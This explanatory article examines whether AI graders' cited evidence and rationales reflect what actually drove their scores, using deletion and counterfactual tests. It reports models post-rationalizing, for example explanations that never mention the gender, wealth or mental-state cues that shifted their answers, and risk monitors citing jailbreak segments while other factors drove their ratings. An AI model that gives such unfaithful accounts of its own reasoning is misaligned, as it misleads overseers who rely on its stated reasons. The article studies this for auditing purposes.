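# Do evidence citations from AI graders reveal the real basis of their scores?

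## What a grader claims when it cites evidence

An AI grader is a model that scores, ranks or classifies text by quality, correctness or risk. Developers use AI graders where human marking would be too slow or too expensive, for instance to compare chatbots on open-ended questions or to supply the reward signal for training another model. Many graders also give written reasons for a score and quote a passage that supposedly earned it.

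Anyone can check that a quotation cited by a grader appears in the graded work, but it is much harder to find out whether the quotation affected the score. A grader can attach a plausible quotation to a score that it reached on other grounds. This matters to a student contesting a mark, and to an engineer who reads a grader's reasons to see whether it rewards the right things.

### Graders that give reasons and graders that don't

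The simplest AI grader is the scalar reward model, which outputs one number for a response. It is a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state into a score. *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (2025) traces its popularity to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of responses, the reward model learns from their preferences, and a language model is then trained to score well with it. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists the opacity of that single number among the design's limitations. A scalar reward model cites no evidence, even though something in the text affected its score.

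An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to give a score or verdict, usually with reasons. *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) lists its inputs as the item to grade, the criteria, a mode of comparison (one item alone, two side by side, or a whole list) and sometimes a reference answer. Its possible outputs are a result, an explanation and suggestions for improvement.

Generative reward models are closely related to AI graders. They write a critique as well as a preference or score, and *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) treats the LLM judge as the most common type. Systems produce the score in different ways, and some take it directly from the generated text. In the version that *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes, the model writes an explanation and then a verdict, and the reward is the model's confidence in the verdict word. Hybrids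 write a critique and output a separate number.

The literature on these models often assumes that the reasons a grader gives are what caused its score. Li and colleagues describe the explanation as highlighting features of the text "that influenced the evaluation". According to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), having to write a critique forces the model to identify the dimensions that matter in the case at hand. Either claim may be true of a particular grader, but the fact that it wrote an explanation doesn't establish this.

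Suppose a student argues that a town should close its high street to cars. The rubric has one criterion, "supports the main claim with specific evidence", scored from 1 to 5. The grader gives a 4 and explains that the essay backs its claim with a measured result: "During the 2019 trial, visits to shops rose by 12 per cent." The whole explanation is the grader's rationale, and the sentence quoted in it is an evidence citation.

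### A grader built to cite

In *Rate, Explain and Cite (REC)*, Hsu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tried to make graders cite evidence reliably. They further trained three open models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, on about 140,000 examples to return a rating, an explanation and supporting quotations. The prompt requires the model to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether a text meets a criterion, then give feedback, and then list statements from that feedback, each with supporting sentences copied from the source material.

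In one worked example, the grader checks whether a summary of a customer-service chat is complete. It says that the summary covers the key points, and under that statement it cites the customer's question about gift wrapping and the agent's reply that wrapping costs $4.99 per item. A reader can verify this in seconds, which is an advantage over a bare "Yes".

The team discarded training examples whose quotations did not appear verbatim in the source. They had twelve machine-learning experts assess outputs on 50 customer-service conversations. The experts marked each rating and explanation as right or wrong, and wrote their own citations for the claims in the explanation. The researchers compared the two sets of citations by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when the grader cites things the experts did not choose or misses things they did. On completeness, the largest REC model's ratings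 were right 96% of the time and its citations scored 0.67. Mistral-7B, a small general model without the extra training, rated correctly 92% of the time, but its citations scored 0.04. The sample is small and both models' rating accuracy is near the maximum, but the gap in citation scores is wide enough to suggest that a grader can rate correctly without being able to produce the quotations a person would choose.

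This evaluation does not test whether the quoted evidence caused the verdict. The verdict comes first, and the instructions then ask for sentences that support the statements already written. Hsu and colleagues use the word "faithfulness" for one of their grading criteria, meaning that a text is factually correct given its source. Researchers who study explanations use the word for something quite different.

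### Four questions about one quotation

Correctness is the easiest thing to check about the 12 per cent quotation. The quotation is correct if the essay contains the sentence and the sentence supports the grader's remark. A grader that wrote "21 per cent" would fail this check, and so would one that quoted the sentence accurately but used it as proof that the essay addresses opposing arguments.

A rationale's plausibility depends on how convincing readers find it. A teacher skimming the rationale finds a statistic from a trial convincing, and would probably find it just as convincing if the grader had made it up and she didn't check.

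A reason is sound if it is a good ground for the score, in this case a 4, whether or not it produced that score. Suppose the essay mentions two paragraphs later that the trial ran in the three weeks before Christmas, and offers no comparison with the year before. The rise is then weak evidence about the effect of closing streets to cars. The quotation is still correct, and a hurried teacher would still accept it, but it is a poor reason for a high mark. If the student did compare the trial with the same weeks in 2018, the reason is sound.

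Suppose a grader has a hidden habit of awarding a 4 to any essay over 600 words and a 2 to anything shorter. That better essay has 900 words, so the grader gives it a 4, then looks for evidence that fits the score and quotes the sentence about the trial. The quotation is accurate, a teacher believes it, and it is a good reason for the score, but it had no influence on the score. The grader would still give a 4 if that sentence were replaced with a remark about the weather. The citation is unfaithful because a faithful citation must identify evidence that influenced the score. Choosing a citation to fit an output reached on other grounds is called post-rationalization.

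The reverse also happens, when a grader faithfully cites a bad reason. For example, it might raise the mark because the student mentions that a professor read the draft, and quote exactly that sentence as its reason. This is the more useful of the two citations for anyone auditing the grader, because it reveals the fault.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes correct citations from faithful ones in systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. A citation is correct if the document supports the statement. To be faithful, the document must also be among those the model retrieved and have had a causal effect on the statement. For example, a model that learned in training that Berlin is Germany's capital may answer from memory, then find a document that says so and cite it. A model that actually used the document would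 give the same answer and citation, so inspecting the output can't separate the two cases. In one condition of the paper's experiment, signs of such post-rationalization appeared in 57% of cases. The paper's definition makes correctness part of faithfulness, but with graders it helps to keep the two apart, since a grader can misquote the passage that influenced its score.

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, use "rationalization bias" to mean systematically producing explanations that convince people but cite features that did not cause the decision. They also concede that nobody can verify faithfulness directly without observing or controlling every relevant feature of the text. Checking correctness requires only the text, and checking soundness requires the rubric and a competent marker, but checking faithfulness requires experiments on the grader.

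### The passage and the written quotation

"This sentence is why the essay got a 4" combines two causal claims: that the sentence, as the grader processed it, raised the score, and that writing out the quotation raised the score. A grader might respond to the sentence, output the 4 and only then quote it, in which case the first claim is true and the second is false. A grader could also first cite an invented statistic that appears nowhere in the essay and then give a high score because of that citation, even though no passage in the essay raised the score.

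Most language models write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends only on the text before it. In the REC format, every citation comes after the score, so the written quotation cannot have influenced the score. But the model had the essay from the start, so the passage it quotes may still be the basis for the score.

A close fit between a grader's reasons and its verdict doesn't show that the reasons produced the verdict. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had LLM judges assess medical and scientific answers against rubric criteria, writing the critique either before or after the verdict. A stronger model then audited whether each critique supported its verdict. Critiques written afterwards fitted better in seven of eight settings, even though they could not have influenced the verdicts, presumably because it is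 easier to argue for a conclusion that has already been stated.

Whether a judge gives its verdict or its reasons first affects the scores. In the same experiments, the judges passed more answers when the verdict came first. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) reports that a judge agreed more closely with human ratings when it gave the score before the explanation. Asking for reasons first therefore changes some verdicts, but this doesn't establish that any particular quotation in those reasons changed them.

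Most of the evidence on how much a model can ignore of what it has just written comes from tasks other than grading. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, interrupted a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, after each sentence of its reasoning and forced it to answer. The answer changed at some point in only 32% of queries. In the rest, the model kept the answer it gave before any reasoning.

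Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* that mistaken reasoning can change a model's answers even when the model doesn't need written reasoning to reach them. They tested five models on four yes-or-no tasks. Replacing a model's written reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of its answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But on a task about spotting anachronisms, where reasoning added little to accuracy, replacing it with reasoning that contained a mistake flipped more than half of every model's answers.

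Cox and colleagues could also predict a model's final answer from its internal activity before it wrote any reasoning. The predictions were very accurate on most tasks and less so on logical deduction, where reasoning helped most. However, this kind of prediction can pick up the next word the model will write rather than a decision it has made. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) examined Qwen3.5-4B just before it named a wrong candidate in its reasoning. A readout of its internal activity recovered that candidate 97% of the time and the eventual answer only 22% of the time, close to chance. Another model showed the opposite pattern on another task, so the finding is a warning about the method and doesn't refute early decisions in general. Stronger evidence for early decisions comes from changing the internal activity. When Cox and colleagues pushed it towards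 the opposite answer, the answer flipped more often than under equally large pushes in unrelated directions. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) did something similar to models deciding whether to call a software tool, and found that the written reasoning often rationalized the flipped decision.

Fact-checking is closer to grading, and *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (Devasier, 2026) examined it using LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model. The model can fill in any position of its output at any step, so it may produce the verdict before the justification that precedes it on the page. Even when instructed to justify first, it fixed the verdict within the first few steps. The verdict still depended on the justification, however. When Devasier supplied the justification and left only the verdict blank, accuracy was 97.1% with good human-written justifications and 57.3%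 with corrupted ones.

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before the visible output, so a quotation that follows the score in the output may already have appeared in that reasoning.

### Necessity, sufficiency and redundancy

The claim that a passage influenced a score is a claim about what would have happened if the passage had been different. *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* (2026) frames this in a way that suits graders, using interventions that hold the trained model fixed, set its inputs to chosen values, and observe the output. Cited evidence is necessary if changing or removing it would change the score. It is sufficient if keeping it while removing the other changeable material would preserve the score. These ideas are much older than language models, and *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) traces them to the philosophers J.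 L. Mackie and David Lewis.

Sufficiency is hard to define because it depends so much on "the other changeable material". Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, distinguishes versions of different strength. The weakest requires the evidence to yield the result when everything else stays the same, while the strongest requires it to do so whatever else varies. The sentence about the trial might secure a 4 within a competent essay but only a 1 on its own. Beckers recommends stating which factors the explanation assumes will stay fixed. For a grader, those would normally include the rubric and the instructions, and perhaps the rest of the essay's prose.

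Necessity looks simpler, but it can mislead when an essay contains more than one piece of evidence that would earn the same score. Suppose the essay also cites a survey in which most shoppers said they came on foot, and the grader gives a 4 to any essay with at least one piece of specific evidence and a 2 to an essay with none. Removing either piece alone would leave the score at 4, so neither is necessary, even though the score depends on having at least one.

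| What the essay keeps | Score |
|---|---|
| Trial and survey | 4 |
| Survey only | 4 |
| Trial only | 4 |
| Neither | 2 |

Removing either the trial or the survey alone leaves the score unchanged, but removing both lowers it by two points. Deleting one passage at a time would therefore wrongly suggest that neither mattered. Each can influence the score without being necessary, because the other is enough to support the same score.

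The same arithmetic applies whenever people assign credit by removing one contributor at a time and measuring the change. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three AI agents that all submit the same perfect answer, which is worth 14 points whether one or all three submit it. Removing any one agent doesn't change the total, so each gets zero credit. The Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages a contributor's effect over every order in which the group could form, splits the 14 points equally.

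Real documents often repeat information. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examined questions about long documents in which the relevant fact appears more than once. For 41–56% of the items, covering only the region that the benchmark treats as the source made that region look unnecessary, although covering every copy changed the answer.

Deleting passages in combination solves only part of the problem. A second grader that stops looking once it finds one specific item could use the trial, turn to the survey only when the trial is missing, and still produce the same numbers as in the table above. Wallat and colleagues allow for this kind of substitution. If someone alters the relevant information in a cited document, they expect a faithful system either to change its statement or to reach the same statement from a different document or from memory. An unchanged score after a deletion is therefore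 weak evidence against a citation. A changed score is better evidence in its favour, provided the grader doesn't change its scores that often when nothing relevant has changed.

### What a true citation can leave out

A citation can pass every test so far and still mislead if it gives only one of several true reasons. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes an example from US public housing. A family has assets above the limit and owns a home fit to live in, and either fact alone disqualifies them. A language model asked to explain the refusal correctly writes that the family's assets exceed $100,000 and cites the right regulation. The family brings its assets under the limit, reapplies, and is refused because of the home.

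Arunkumar V used a fixed set of rules to make each decision and had the model only explain it, so the changes that would have reversed each refusal could be computed exactly. Acting on a single reason is enough only if that reason overlaps with every other reason for the refusal. Across 20 models, 37% of the explanations that fully covered one true reason, in cases with several, left the applicant no way to succeed by changing only the things cited. LLM judges asked whether the stated reasons were correct passed nearly all the explanations. A strong judge did much better when asked whether acting on the explanation would work.

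A citation is complete, in this sense, if it names every influence that materially affected the score, alone or in combination with others. This differs from what Wallat and colleagues call comprehensiveness, which means that every key statement in an answer has a source. An essay grader could support each sentence of its feedback with a quotation and still omit half of what influenced the score.

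Suppose the high-street essay gets a 2, and the grader cites the missing source for the 12 per cent figure. The missing source did hold the score down, but so did the student's non-native phrasing, which the rubric doesn't mention. Either fault alone would have kept the score at 2, so the essay gets another 2 after the student adds the source. Deleting or repairing the cited fault would not have exposed the grader's failure to mention the phrasing in its rationale. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) accordingly measures how often an irrelevant label changes an LLM judge's verdict separately from how often the judge's written reason mentions the label.

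## Removing or changing the cited evidence

The most direct way to check whether a cited passage affected a score is to delete the passage and grade the text again. If the sentence about the trial is why the high-street essay got a 4, the essay should score lower without it. Anyone who can use a grader can run this test, even if the grader's inner workings are secret. But the results are easy to misread, because a score can also fall when the deletion leaves the essay disjointed, and many graders change their scores even when the essay stays the same.

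### How a deletion test works

A deletion test has four steps:

1. Grade the original text, and record the score and the passages that the grader cites for it.
2. Delete those passages, leaving the rest of the text, the rubric and the instructions alone.
3. Grade the shortened text in a new session, so that the grader can't see its earlier answer.
4. Subtract the new score from the original one.

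DeYoung and colleagues introduced the usual formula under the name "comprehensiveness", which here has nothing to do with whether every statement has a source. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives it as

$$\text{COMP} = s(x) - s(x_{\setminus R})$$

where $x$ is the original text, $x_{\setminus R}$ is the text without the cited passages $R$, and $s$ is the model's score for the verdict it originally gave. A positive result means that the model became less confident in that verdict once the passages were gone. For a judge that outputs only a mark from 1 to 5, $s$ is simply the mark.

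Suppose a researcher tests the citation in the high-street essay. She has the AI grader score the original essay 20 times. She also has it score the essay 20 times with the sentence about the trial removed, and 20 times with a different sentence of equal length removed, which she picks at random for each run.

| Version of the essay | Runs scoring 4 | Runs scoring 3 | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
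| Unchanged | 18 | 2 | 3.9 |
| Without a random sentence | 16 | 4 | 3.8 |
| Without the trial sentence | 6 | 14 | 3.3 |

Deleting the trial sentence lowers the mean score by 0.6. Deleting any other sentence of that length lowers it by 0.1, so about 0.5 of the drop is due to this particular sentence. The top row gives the noise floor, which is how often the score changes when nothing relevant has changed. The grader gives an untouched essay a score other than its usual 4 in 10% of runs.

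If she had graded each version only once, she would have had a 30% chance of getting a 4 after deleting the trial sentence and wrongly dismissing the citation. If the sentence mattered no more than any other, she would have had a 20% chance of getting a 3 and wrongly confirming the citation.

Published tests often lack one of these comparisons. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, trained a model called ARBITER to label prompts as safe or unsafe and to list the phrases that make a prompt unsafe. On prompts it had correctly flagged, its confidence in "unsafe" averaged 0.99. Deleting every phrase it cited lowered that average by between 0.44 and 0.81, depending on the training and test data. Drops this large suggest that the citations of a grader trained on marked evidence can be faithful. However, the paper reports no comparison with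 random deletions. Garbling the prompt could account for some of the smaller drops, though probably not for a drop of 0.81.

*Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (2026) examined models that predict whether a scientific paper will be accepted. Deleting evidence from the papers moved one model's score by an average of 0.125 standard deviations, up or down. But on the 93 papers where the researchers could also delete neutral text as a control, the two deletions had almost the same effect. They differed by 0 to 0.031 standard deviations for the three models tested, and each margin of error included zero. Just rewording a passage moved the first model's score by 0.082 standard deviations, though on a different set of papers.

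The noise floor also varies widely between graders. Engineers usually try to remove it by setting the temperature (how randomly a model picks its next word) to zero. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four LLM judges ten times each on identical comparisons at temperature zero. The most stable judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its verdict between runs in 0.13% of cases on one benchmark, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 5–10%. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

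An average noise floor can mislead about a particular essay because the noise is concentrated in close calls. Ayyagari's main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, changed its verdict in about 5% of cases overall, but in about 40% of cases on the items where its verdict ever changed. An essay on the border between a 3 and a 4 therefore needs its own re-runs. Ayyagari recommends at least five re-runs for anyone publishing a ranking based on a judge.

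### Sentences from maths lessons

In *From Scoring to Explanations*, Bueno, Bühler and colleagues (2026) applied deletion tests to rubric scores for teaching. They used transcripts of American elementary maths lessons, divided into 6,005 segments of about 15 minutes each. An expert had rated each segment from 1 to 7 on the quality of the teacher's feedback. The researchers used 4,775 segments for training and 1,230 for testing.

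They compared two kinds of grader. Eight were small language models, such as BERT, that they fine-tuned (trained further) to output a single score. The other nine were general language models, such as Llama and Qwen, that they prompted to score a transcript. For every test segment, the researchers obtained a list of the ten sentences that had supposedly influenced the score most. They then deleted these one at a time, starting at the top, and had the same model score what was left.

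The general models chose their own ten sentences. The fine-tuned models can't generate text, so the researchers used SHAP to choose theirs, which estimates each sentence's Shapley value (its average contribution to the score) by removing different combinations of sentences and measuring how the score changes.

The change from the $i$-th deletion is

$$\Delta_i = f(x_{-r_{i-1}}) - f(x_{-r_i})$$

where $f$ is the model's score and $x_{-r_i}$ is the transcript after the $i$-th deletion. A positive value means that the score fell. The paper's headline figure is the average of the ten changes. The intermediate scores cancel out, so this average is simply the original score minus the final score, divided by ten.

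Rises and falls in score also cancel out when averaged. Suppose deleting the cited sentences lowers one transcript from a 6 to a 4 and raises another from a 2 to a 4. The citations influenced both scores, but the average change is zero. This is a risk with this rubric, because a good citation for a low score would be an example of poor feedback, and deleting it should raise the score.

The researchers ran random deletions, matched for sentence length, on six of the models:

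| Scoring model | Who or what chose the sentences | Total fall after ten chosen deletions | Average fall per chosen deletion | Average fall per random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT large | SHAP | 0.329 | 0.0329 | 0.0082 |
| ALBERT base | SHAP | 0.219 | 0.0219 | 0.0075 |
| DeBERTaV3 large | SHAP | 0.049 | 0.0049 | −0.0064 |
| Qwen3 235B | The model itself | 0.388 | 0.0388 | −0.0036 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | The model itself | 0.174 | 0.0174 | −0.0076 |
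| Mistral Small | The model itself | 0.033 | 0.0033 | 0.0016 |

For all six models, deleting the chosen sentences lowered the score more than deleting random ones, though the difference was tiny for Mistral Small. Even the largest total drop was less than 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, but ten sentences are a small part of a segment that can have more than 200.

The average fall per deletion was 0.018 points across all eight fine-tuned models and 0.017 across all nine language models. These averages alone don't support Bueno and colleagues' conclusion that SHAP's explanations are substantially more faithful than those of the language models.

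The order in which the scores fell is better evidence for the paper's conclusion. Deleting the sentence that SHAP ranked first lowered the average score of every fine-tuned model for which the paper gives step-by-step results. For five of the nine language models, deleting the sentence that the model itself ranked first raised the average score. More than a third of Qwen3 235B's total fall came from deleting the tenth sentence, which should have been the least important on the list. The fine-tuned models' scores also varied much less between transcripts. BERT large's total fall is about 80% of the standard deviation of its scores, compared with about a third for Qwen3 235B.

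Still, the comparison has serious problems. The researchers ran SHAP only on the fine-tuned models, so either the explanation method or the scoring model could have caused the difference. SHAP also has a built-in advantage in a deletion test, because it selects sentences by estimating how removing them changes the score, which is almost exactly what the test measures.

The language models also had an unusual task, because they scored the transcript and cited evidence in response to separate prompts. The first prompt included an example of every score from 1 to 7. The second gave them the finished score, described it as an expert's annotation, and asked which ten sentences had most influenced it, so each model was explaining what looked like someone else's judgement. A grader that cites evidence in the same response as its score might do better.

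Another experiment in the paper avoids part of the problem by keeping the scoring model fixed. The researchers deleted sentences that SHAP had selected for the fine-tuned models and had the language models score the shortened transcripts. Deleting the top sentence often shifted the language model's score sharply, and further deletions changed it little. So the transcripts probably contained sentences that influenced the language models more than the ones those models ranked first.

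*Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues, 2024) had language models classify short texts and name the words that mattered. The study also identified important words from the same models' internal activity, then masked each set of words and counted how often the classification changed. Masking the words that the models named changed it less often. The models are old and the task isn't rubric grading, but the result is consistent with Bueno's.

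On average, the ten sentences SHAP listed as important had only one or two in common with the ten listed by a language model. Some of SHAP's choices would make little sense to a teacher, such as "635." and "1, 2, 3.", which are among the paper's randomly drawn examples. If fragments like these affected the score, SHAP's list correctly reflects a fault in the scoring model, as a faithful explanation should. The fine-tuned models were poor graders. Their average error was between 0.96 and 1.00 points, while giving every transcript the same middling score would have produced an error of 0.96.

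### Testing the factors that a model left out

Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, avoided several of these problems. The models they tested made a decision and cited the reasons for it in a single response. The researchers counted any change in the decision, so rises and falls could not cancel out. They also tested factors that a model hadn't cited, which can show whether it left out something more important.

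They gave the models two tasks. In one, a model read a profile of a client with 18 features, such as age and financial goals, and recommended one of 13 financial advisors. In the other, it rated the risk of a prompt from 1 to 5. Each prompt combined an ordinary request with three or four risky segments, such as a request for illegal advice or an attempt to get a model to ignore its safety rules (jailbreaking). Each task had 100 synthetic examples. In both, the model had to choose the three factors that most influenced its decision from a fixed list and rank them.

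The paper's count of eight models includes GPT-5.4 four times, at different levels of reasoning effort. The other four are Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

To measure necessity, the researchers changed one factor and ran the model three times. They replaced client features with very different values, such as the opposite end of an age scale, and deleted risky segments outright. The necessity score is

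$$PN(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbb{I}\left[M(x_{-f}^{(t)}) \neq y\right]$$

where $y$ is the original decision, $M(x_{-f}^{(t)})$ is the model's decision on trial $t$ after the change to factor $f$, and $n$ is the number of valid trials. The symbol $\mathbb{I}$ stands for 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. PN is therefore the share of trials in which the decision changed.

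To measure sufficiency, they kept one factor and removed the others:

$$PS(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbb{I}\left[M(x_{+f}^{(t)}) = y\right]$$

PS is the share of trials in which the model still made its original decision. The list of advisors and the ordinary part of the prompt stayed in every trial.

Suppose a model rates a prompt 4 and cites the prompt's jailbreak segment. Without that segment, the model rates the prompt 3, 4 and 3 on three trials, so PN is 2/3. With only that segment and the ordinary request, it gives 3, 3 and 4, so PS is 1/3. Removing the segment usually changes the rating, but the segment usually isn't enough to produce a 4 without the others.

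The researchers then compared the order in which a model cited its three factors with the factors' PN and PS scores. They used the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 if two orderings are identical, −1 if one reverses the other, and averages around 0 if they are unrelated.

| Task | Correlation with necessity | Correlation with sufficiency | Stronger uncited factor (necessity) | Stronger uncited factor (sufficiency) |
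|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor recommendation | 0.349 | 0.354 | 57.6% | 58.1% |
| Prompt risk | 0.431 | 0.580 | 25.8% | 8.9% |

The order in which models cite factors therefore gives only a little information. Scores for individual models ranged from 0.014 for Haiku 4.5 on prompt risk under necessity to 0.755 for Gemini 3.5 Flash on the same task under sufficiency. With three factors to order and no ties, each response can score only 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, so even a fairly high average includes many responses that put the factors in the wrong order.

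The last two columns show how often at least one uncited factor scored higher than the weakest of the three cited ones. The figures for prompt risk are low partly because the prompts contained few factors. If a prompt has three risky segments and the model cites all three, none are left uncited, and if it has four, only one is. A client profile always has 15 uncited features, any of which could outscore the weakest cited one.

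That makes the advisor figures look worse than they should, because each score comes from only three trials and the highest of 15 noisy scores will often be high by luck. The models look better on averages. The mean necessity score was 0.584 for the three cited features and 0.561 for the three highest-scoring uncited features. Matching the uncited features is a reasonably good result, since the researchers picked them for their high scores. Models seem to cite factors that matter but leave out others that matter about as much.

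In the prompt-risk task, models cited jailbreak attempts, when present, more often than any other risk. But harmful requests and requests for illegal advice had more influence on the rating by both measures. Someone who read only the citations would therefore misjudge which risks most affect the monitor's ratings.

The paper doesn't report how often ratings change when unchanged inputs are re-run, but one of its checks comes close to measuring this. In that check, using Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, the researchers replaced risky segments with different wordings of the same risk. The rating changed in about 31% of trials, whether the model had ranked the factor first, second or third. Across all eight models, deleting the third-ranked factor changed the rating in only 22% of trials. The two figures come from different sets of models, but they suggest that a third citation on this task may give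 a reader very little information about the basis of the rating.

Reasoning effort clearly affected which factors GPT-5.4 cited. The table shows how often it left out a factor with a higher sufficiency score than one it cited, and how well its ordering of factors matched the sufficiency scores on the advisor task.

| Reasoning effort | Stronger factor left out, advisors | Stronger factor left out, prompt risk | Rank correlation, advisors |
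|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 25% | 0.288 |
| Low | 60% | 12% | 0.515 |
| Medium | 48% | 9% | 0.450 |
| High | 40% | 3% | 0.498 |

The model left out fewer strong factors with each increase in reasoning effort. Its ordering improved from no reasoning to low effort, then stopped improving. The paper reports the steady reduction in omissions only for sufficiency.

The prompt also described the test to these models, which most graders' prompts don't do, by telling them to consider whether the outcome would change if a factor were different and whether that factor alone would determine it. A grader asked only to quote supporting evidence has less reason to choose the quotation that changed its score.

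### Comparing a concept's effect with its mentions

The tests so far start from a list of citations and check whether each cited item mattered. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) instead measured the effect of every concept in a question and compared it with how often the model's explanations mentioned that concept.

In one example, GPT-3.5 had to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. It chose the woman 74% of the time, and its explanations mentioned age, skills and character. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it chose the older candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. None of its explanations for either version mentioned gender.

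To do this systematically, they used a second language model, GPT-4o, to list the concepts in each question and rewrite the question with one concept changed or removed. They collected 50 answers to each version. The causal effect of a concept $C$ is

$$CE(x, C) = \frac{1}{|\mathbb{C}'|}\sum_{c' \in \mathbb{C}'} D_{KL}\left(P(Y \mid x_{c \to c'}) \,\|\, P(Y \mid x)\right)$$

Here $P(Y \mid x)$ is how often the model gives each answer to the original question, and $P(Y \mid x_{c \to c'})$ is the same for a version in which the concept's value changes from $c$ to $c'$. $D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two sets of frequencies are. The formula averages this over the alternative values $\mathbb{C}'$. A concept has an effect of zero if changing its value doesn't change how often the model gives each answer.

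The explanation-implied effect of a concept is the share of explanations, across the original and altered questions, that present the concept as a reason for the answer. Faithfulness is the correlation between these shares and the concepts' effects on the answers. It is high if a model often mentions the concepts that have large effects and rarely mentions the ones that don't.

One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale. The low-income man was asking for help with measurements, and the rich man was checking the oven. The model had to say who was "generally incompetent", with "undetermined" as one of the options. GPT-4o's results were:

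| Concept | Measured effect | Share of explanations that cite it |
|---|---|---|
| What the men were doing | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| What they had signed up for | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Their wealth | 0.64 | 0.00 |

GPT-4o almost always answered "undetermined" and explained that the men's actions were ambiguous. When the researchers removed the information about wealth, it often chose the man who was asking for help, although his actions were just as ambiguous. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training had made the model cautious about questions that mention social groups. This caution may be desirable, but the model's explanation didn't mention it. The faithfulness score for this question was −0.34.

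The same thing happened with medical exam questions. In a question about a young woman who had collapsed during cheerleading practice, removing the information about her mental state on arrival affected Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers more than removing anything else, with an effect of 0.32. Its explanations never mentioned her mental state but always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07.

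A single faithfulness score can hide faults like these. GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 on the bake-sale question because it often mentioned what the men were doing, which affected its answers. But their wealth also had a substantial effect (0.28), and only 2% of the explanations mentioned it. The overall scores are imprecise because the researchers used only 30 questions for each task. GPT-4o's score on the social questions was 0.56, with a 90% credible interval from 0.24 to 0.86. All three models are now old, so the method matters more than the scores. If it were applied to an essay grader, it would measure the effect of a student's phrasing even if no rationale mentioned it.

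### The case against deletion tests

In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue that such tests are unreliable for language models. A model can give different answers to the same input, and even a missing comma can affect its response. Cutting pieces out of a text can make it so unnatural that the model behaves oddly, for example by refusing to answer. A model may also ignore the text and rely on what it learned in training. The researchers call the explanations themselves "questionably faithful", but argue that the tests can't show which ones to trust.

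Some of these problems have simple remedies. Running the model again on the unchanged text shows how much of a change in its output is noise. A sham edit, which changes the wording but not the evidence, shows how much is due to sensitivity to wording. Sham edits also help when a language model rewrites the text. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that models may respond to hidden patterns in synthetic text and may prefer their own writing. This could have affected Matton's results, because the researchers tested GPT-4o on altered questions that it had written itself. Testing it on its own paraphrases of the questions, with no concept changed, would show how large the problem is. For the same reason, experiments that plant text need a matching version with nothing planted.

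Unnatural inputs are harder to deal with. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) describes the problem. If a model's confidence falls when part of a text is removed, the removal certainly caused the fall. But people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned to use as evidence, and its response to a kind of text absent from its training may not reflect that. Rewriting a text one concept at a time can also produce unnatural inputs. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) gives an example in which a patient's age and menopause status become inconsistent.

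Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, offer two controls. The first is to compare each explanation with 50 random selections of the same size, which leave the text just as unnatural. The second is to alter the text in two ways and see whether the results agree. They kept the 20% of words ranked highest in each explanation and either deleted the rest or replaced them with words from other texts. The explanations came from the models' internal activity rather than their own statements, but the same controls would work for citations.

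Both controls changed the conclusions. In 18 of 56 combinations of model, task and explanation method, the explanation did worse than random selections under deletion. When Llama 3.2 judged whether one sentence follows from another, one type of explanation beat 86% of random selections under deletion but only 43% under replacement. For Qwen 2.5 the figure was about 77% either way, which is much stronger evidence that the explanation was faithful. In a separate test on steps of written reasoning, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model got a high raw deletion score of 0.95, but its explanations beat only 19% of random selections because deleting almost anything had a large effect.

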